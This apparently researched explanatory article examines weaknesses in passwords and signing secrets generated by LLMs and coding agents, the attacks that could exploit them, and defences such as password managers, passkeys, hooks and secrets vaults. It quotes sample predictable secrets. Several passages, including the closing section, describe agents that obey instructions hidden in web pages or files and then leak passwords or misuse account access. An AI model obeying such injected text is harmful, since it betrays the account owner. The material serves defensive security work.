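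An attacker has better odds if they can tell that an LLM built the service. Irregular warns that someone who suspects a particular model could try that model's likely passwords first. It adds that a recognisable password in a file can reveal which model helped write the file. Even if a public repository contains no passwords, the model may be identifiable from other signs, such as a co-author label. The attacker would still need a server that accepts logins from the internet and, in most cases, a valid username.

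### The nearest real attacks

As of early December 2026, no public report appears to have traced a break-in to a random-looking password from an LLM. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a login with a guessed password looks like any other, and an investigator who finds that an attacker guessed such a password may have no reason to ask how the owner chose it. Researchers could also look for attempted logins in the logs of honeypots, the decoy servers they run to record attacks. If attackers had started using Irregular's list, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w` should appear in those logs.

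The closest known attack exploits weaker passwords. Check Point Research's *Inside GoBruteforcer* (2026) describes a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, that breaks into databases and file servers by guessing login details. Its operators send out lists of 200 username and password combinations, drawing the passwords from a pool of usually 375 to 600 common weak ones. On one hijacked machine, Check Point Research found tools for emptying cryptocurrency wallets, and payment records showed that at least some of the thefts had succeeded.

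AI is relevant to these attacks mainly because of the usernames. The botnet's lists include `appuser` and `myuser`, which have appeared in database tutorials for years. When Check Point Research asked two LLMs to set up a MySQL database, both wrote nearly identical configurations with stock usernames like these. Check Point attributes the current attacks to the mass reuse of such AI-generated examples and to old server software with default passwords, but it doesn't think the botnet specifically targets AI-built servers.

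Check Point Research estimates that more than 50,000 servers may be vulnerable, though this is a rough upper limit that ignores usernames and access restrictions. The botnet's current lists are very unlikely to include a password like `Rt7xK9mP2vNqL4wB`, which one of Irregular's agents wrote for a MariaDB server. But its operators could add such strings without any new technique, and the agent's file already used the guessable username `user`.

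A test of AI-built web applications shows more directly how reused passwords and keys can let an attacker in. For *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025), a researcher at the web-security company Invicti had various LLMs build 20,656 applications. The researcher varied the prompts, themes and temperature, but each model kept reusing its own set of passwords and keys. Several models used the string `supersecretkey`, which appeared in 1,182 applications (5.7%).

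Many of these secrets sign login tokens, which record who the user is and what they may do. The session-cookie keys that Morkonda and colleagues counted have a similar role. In one application built by GPT-5, the signing secret was `supersecretjwt`, the secret that model produced most often. The researcher used it to turn an ordinary customer's token into an administrator's and opened the site's management pages.

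Signing secrets carry a risk that login passwords don't, because anyone with an account has a signed token and can use it to check guesses at the secret on their own computer, without stealing a database or hitting a login limit. Invicti's examples are ordinary words that any attacker might try. A random-looking secret from an LLM would be harder to guess, but the attacker could still try as many guesses as they liked. Invicti has since added the secrets LLMs commonly produce to its website scanner.

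### How serious the experts think it is

Irregular's co-founder Dan Lahav told Sky News that anyone with an LLM-generated password should change it immediately, and that "even old computers can crack them" in a relatively short time. Malwarebytes wrote that using AI to make a password is likely to give it to a criminal. Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, told ITPro that using AI to make passwords is a "risky practice".

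Graeme Stewart, head of public sector at the security company Check Point, put the problem in the "avoidable, high-impact when it goes wrong" category rather than the "everyone is about to be hacked" category, and said the fix was simple.

Lahav's claim about old computers is right for a stolen fast hash, and for Claude's most common passwords in almost any setting. It is too broad for a GPT-5.2 or Gemini password protected by a slow hash or a login limit. No evidence so far supports Malwarebytes' claim. Stewart's assessment fits the evidence better, given GitGuardian's low count and no known break-ins. Changing an AI-made password is still sensible, since it takes a few minutes and the account may be valuable.

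Stewart's word "avoidable" applies less well to coding agents. People can choose not to ask a chatbot for a password, but a developer may not know that an agent has generated one. Lahav likewise said that people may be exposed simply because they gave an AI a complicated task. Schneier found the weakness unsurprising but considers it a problem because autonomous agents will be creating accounts.

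One reader of Schneier's post disagreed about the main danger. The reader argued that a secure generator would fix the weak passwords, but an agent that can see a password, even a perfectly random one, might still reveal it to an attacker who hides instructions in a web page or file.

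## Advice to users and developers, and the AI companies' response

People who asked a chatbot for a password know which one to replace. Developers have a harder task, because a coding agent may have chosen passwords they have never seen. AI companies could spare both groups much of this work by making their models run a secure password generator by default.

### Replacing a chatbot's password

Irregular advises people not to use LLM-generated passwords, and Lahav urges anyone already using one to replace it. Email accounts should come first. A criminal who gets into someone's email can use it to reach all their other accounts, according to the UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Using passwords to protect your devices & data* (2023).

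The same leaflet suggests Have I Been Pwned, a free website that tells people whether their details appear in known data breaches. A clean result is little evidence that a chatbot's password is safe, because an attacker could guess one of the passwords Claude often generates even if it had never leaked.

Websites can't do much to force the change. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the current US rules (SP 800-63B, revision 4), tells services to demand a new password only when they have evidence of a compromise. The blocklists NIST requires must also match the whole password, not parts of it. A site could therefore block `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, but not every password that begins with `G7$kL9#m`.

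To replace an AI-generated password, NIST's *How Do I Create a Good Password?* (2025), a page for the general public, strongly recommends a password manager. The manager makes a different random password for every site, so a breach at one doesn't expose accounts at the others. NIST also tells people to turn on multifactor authentication, which requires something besides the password, such as a code from an app, so an attacker who guesses the password can't log in with it alone. This matters most for the manager's own login, which protects all the other passwords.

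### How a passkey removes the guessable secret

A passkey replaces the password with a pair of digital keys. The NI Cyber Security Centre's *Passkeys* explains that the user's device keeps the private key and the website stores the public one. At each login the site sends a fresh random value, the device signs it with the private key, and the site checks the signature with the public key. The private key never goes to the site, so a thief who copies the site's database gets only public keys, which can't log anyone in.

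With a passkey, the device generates the keys itself, so neither the user nor a chatbot can choose something predictable. Manthorpe reports advice from Robert Hann of the security company Entrust to use "passkeys such as face and fingerprint ID". That wording treats the face or fingerprint as the passkey, but the NCSC explains that a face, fingerprint or PIN only unlocks it.

In January 2025, Britain's NCSC still considered passkeys unready for mass adoption. In April 2026, it made them the first choice for consumers and stopped recommending passwords wherever a site offers passkeys. For sites that don't, it recommends a password manager and two-step verification. The NCSC's *Leave passwords in the past* says passkeys are at least as secure as the strongest password combined with two-step verification. Computer Weekly reports that one reason for the change was that people can now move passkeys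 between Android and Apple phones.

If a site still accepts the old password after a user adds a passkey, an attacker can still guess it, so the user should also replace the password or switch it off.

### Is a long, memorable phrase good enough?

Manthorpe's article says "the universal advice" for people who can't use a passkey is to pick a long, memorable phrase without asking an AI. But NIST now suggests a phrase only for people who can't use a password manager, and the NCSC's April announcement doesn't mention phrases. The NCSC's 2023 leaflet does recommend three random words, with `CupFishBiro` as its example. That example has 11 characters, fewer than NIST's 15-character minimum for a password used alone.

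NIST's example passphrase, "cassette lava baby", has 18 characters. To show the value of length, NIST calculates that a computer making 100 billion guesses a second would need more than 500 years to try every string of 15 lowercase letters. But that calculation assumes random letters, whereas an attacker who expects a phrase would combine whole words.

Published word lists for making passphrases often contain 7,776 words, because five dice can land in that many ways. Each word chosen by dice adds log₂ 7,776, or about 12.9, bits of entropy. The table shows how long an attacker who has the list would need to try every phrase, at NIST's speed and at the 10,000 guesses a second that Dropbox assumes for a slow hash:

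| Random words | Entropy | 100 billion guesses a second | 10,000 guesses a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39 bits | 5 seconds | 1.5 years |
| 4 | 52 bits | 10 hours | 11,600 years |
| 5 | 65 bits | 9 years | 90 million years |
| 6 | 78 bits | 70,000 years | 700 billion years |

A password of three random words is plenty when a login page limits attempts, but not when attackers have stolen a database of passwords stored with a fast hash. Six words give a comfortable margin in both cases. NIST says sites should set their maximum password length to at least 64 characters and accept spaces.

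These figures hold only if dice or a program chooses the words. People tend to pick song lyrics, quotations or the first few objects that come to mind. If someone picks three words from 500 that an attacker would also think of, there are at most 125 million possible phrases, or 27 bits, which matches Irregular's estimate for a Claude password. The true figure for the phrase would be lower because people choose some words more often than others.

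Asking a chatbot to choose the words is unlikely to help. A reader commenting on Schneier's post asked ChatGPT for random words and got about 25,000, nearly all from the same set of 50 or so. Three words drawn at random from 50 would have only about 17 bits of entropy. ChatGPT may have got stuck in a loop during one very long answer, so a short request might produce more variety, but using dice avoids that uncertainty.

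A memorable phrase is most useful for the few passwords that a password manager can't fill in, such as the one that unlocks the manager.

### What developers should replace and review

Irregular advises security teams to look for passwords that an LLM or coding agent may have generated and to replace them. The agent's log is the best evidence of where a password came from. Without a log, the safe course is to replace any password whose origin is unknown.

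The developer has to change the password in the database or service itself, not only in the file. Deleting a password from public code isn't enough, because earlier versions of the file remain in the project's history. Replacing a secret that signs login tokens also cancels every token signed with the old secret, including any an attacker forged, although users then have to log in again.

GitGuardian says a secrets vault, password manager or similar tool should generate all new passwords. A secrets vault is a protected store that gives programs the passwords they need while they run. Using one with a secure generator guards against both weak and leaked passwords.

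NIST's rules are another reason not to use LLMs to generate passwords. They require that a password be either chosen by the user or assigned at random by the service. A federal service that let an LLM write its users' initial passwords would seem to break that rule.

Irregular also tells developers to review AI-written code for hard-coded passwords. In practice, this means rejecting every password in the code, however random it looks. GitGuardian suggests automating part of the check with its tool ggshield, which can scan the actions of Claude Code and Cursor for exposed secrets. GitGuardian has a commercial interest in that advice, but scanning for secrets is sensible whichever tool a team uses.

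Curran told ITPro that organisations should ban public chatbots for security-sensitive tasks, require approved password managers and train their staff. These rules would help with employees who ask ChatGPT for a password, but they wouldn't stop a coding agent from generating one without being asked. Curran also recommends passkeys or multifactor authentication. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC is holding back from recommending passkeys for business applications because many organisations have older systems that don't support them.

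### Why a written instruction isn't enough

Developers can put standing instructions for coding agents in a text file called AGENTS.md. A line such as "Always use `openssl rand` for passwords" is easy to add and probably helps, but Irregular ranks such instructions below technical controls that block or override passwords an agent makes up itself.

The instruction is only more text for the model to read, so it makes the right action more likely but can't guarantee it. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) says that when something must never happen, "an instruction is the wrong tool". According to Anthropic, Claude usually follows such rules but can fail to in long sessions, in ambiguous situations, or when a file contains hidden instructions from an attacker.

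The agent may not read the file. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code by default ignores AGENTS.md if the project has a CLAUDE.md, Anthropic's equivalent, or a CLAUDE.local.md, which holds personal notes. A developer who adds a CLAUDE.local.md could therefore switch off the team's password rule without noticing.

A technical control works regardless of what the model does. Claude Code, for example, supports hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points, such as just before a file edit. A hook could search the new text for a hard-coded password, block the edit, and return an error with an instruction to use a secure generator. Administrators can also set rules that individual developers can't override. Anthropic also offers hooks in which a model makes the decision, but these would bring back the uncertainty that the control was meant to remove.

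A hook catches only the cases its author anticipated. For example, a hook that checks file edits would miss a password that the agent types directly into a database command. It is safer to override the agent's choice. The system that puts the software on a server can always generate a new database password, which replaces any password the agent wrote in the file.

### What the AI companies have done

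Irregular wants AI companies to train their models to prefer secure ways of generating passwords and to instruct their coding agents to do the same. Lahav compared this to a person reaching for a calculator. Making secure generation the default would protect even people who have never heard of the problem.

The default has to specify a secure tool. One reader of Schneier's post argued in March that LLMs already create perfect passwords because they call a suitable program, and reported that theirs had used `openssl rand` and `rand()`. `openssl rand` is secure, but in most programming languages `rand()` is as unsuitable for passwords as Python's `random` module. Another reader suggested replacing the password-like strings in training data with instructions to call a tool. That might make models more likely to call one, but a chatbot without tools would still have to refuse and refer the user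 to a password manager.

Google and Anthropic declined to comment to Sky News, which also contacted OpenAI but printed no reply. None of the three companies had answered Gizmodo when it published its article. None appears to have responded publicly to the findings since, though a brief mention in release notes would be easy to miss.

Claude Code's improvement between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 was not a response to the published study. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, dates Opus 4.6 to 5 February, 13 days before the findings appeared. Anthropic and OpenAI have since added password-manager features, but these help agents use existing passwords, not create new ones.

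A company could make the change without announcing it, for instance by adding a line to a system prompt. Willison, a programmer who follows these prompts closely, notes that Anthropic is the only major AI lab to publish them for its chat products. Outsiders can look for a password rule in the prompts for Claude's apps, but not in those for ChatGPT or Gemini. A rule would matter more in Claude Code, but Anthropic doesn't publish that prompt, as Willison pointed out in September. A system prompt rule also wouldn't apply to programmers who use a model through a service such as Amazon Bedrock. A change made by training the model would apply to them, but outsiders could detect it only by testing the model.

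### The dispute over server exposure

When Gemini 3 Pro generated a password for Irregular, the output included a warning against using it because it had been "processed through servers". Irregular says this misrepresents the risk, which is that the password is weak. GitGuardian, however, treats exposure as a serious problem in itself and considers the password leaked before it reaches the developer's machine. It points out that the password crosses the network, that the AI company will know it, and that an agent may save it in a log file.

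Both risks are real, and each can exist without the other:

| How the user gets the password | Predictable | AI company receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Online chatbot writes it | Yes | Yes |
| Open model on the user's own computer writes it | Yes | No |
| Online chatbot runs a secure generator and shows the result | No | Yes |
| Password manager generates it | No | No |

Predictability is a more serious risk than exposure for most people, because any stranger who knows the patterns in the model's passwords can exploit it, while exploiting exposure requires getting into the AI company's systems, the user's chat history or the agent's logs. Irregular is therefore right that Gemini's warning is misleading. A user who already trusts Google with their email might reasonably dismiss it and keep a weak password.

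"Leaked" is a strong word for what GitGuardian describes, since users also send ordinary passwords to websites at login, normally over an encrypted connection. But the website needs the password and should store only a hash, whereas the AI company doesn't need it and may keep it as readable text in the conversation. An agent can avoid most of this exposure by sending the generator's output straight to a vault without displaying it, and its log would still show that it ran the right command.

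### How agents should log in

Besides the weak passwords that agents may choose for new accounts, Schneier warns that authenticating autonomous agents has "all sorts of deep problems". His post doesn't list them, but passkeys illustrate one. A passkey normally works only after a person unlocks it with a face, fingerprint or PIN. An agent working alone can't complete that step, so either someone has to be there to approve the login or the agent needs another kind of credential.

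Secure login also can't ensure that the agent does what its owner wants. A reader of Schneier's post calls an agent that follows an attacker's hidden instructions a "confused deputy", the security term for a program tricked into misusing its legitimate access. Such an agent might send money or delete files from an account it's logged in to without ever seeing the password. The site would detect only a valid login, so limiting what the agent may do in the account matters as much as protecting the password.
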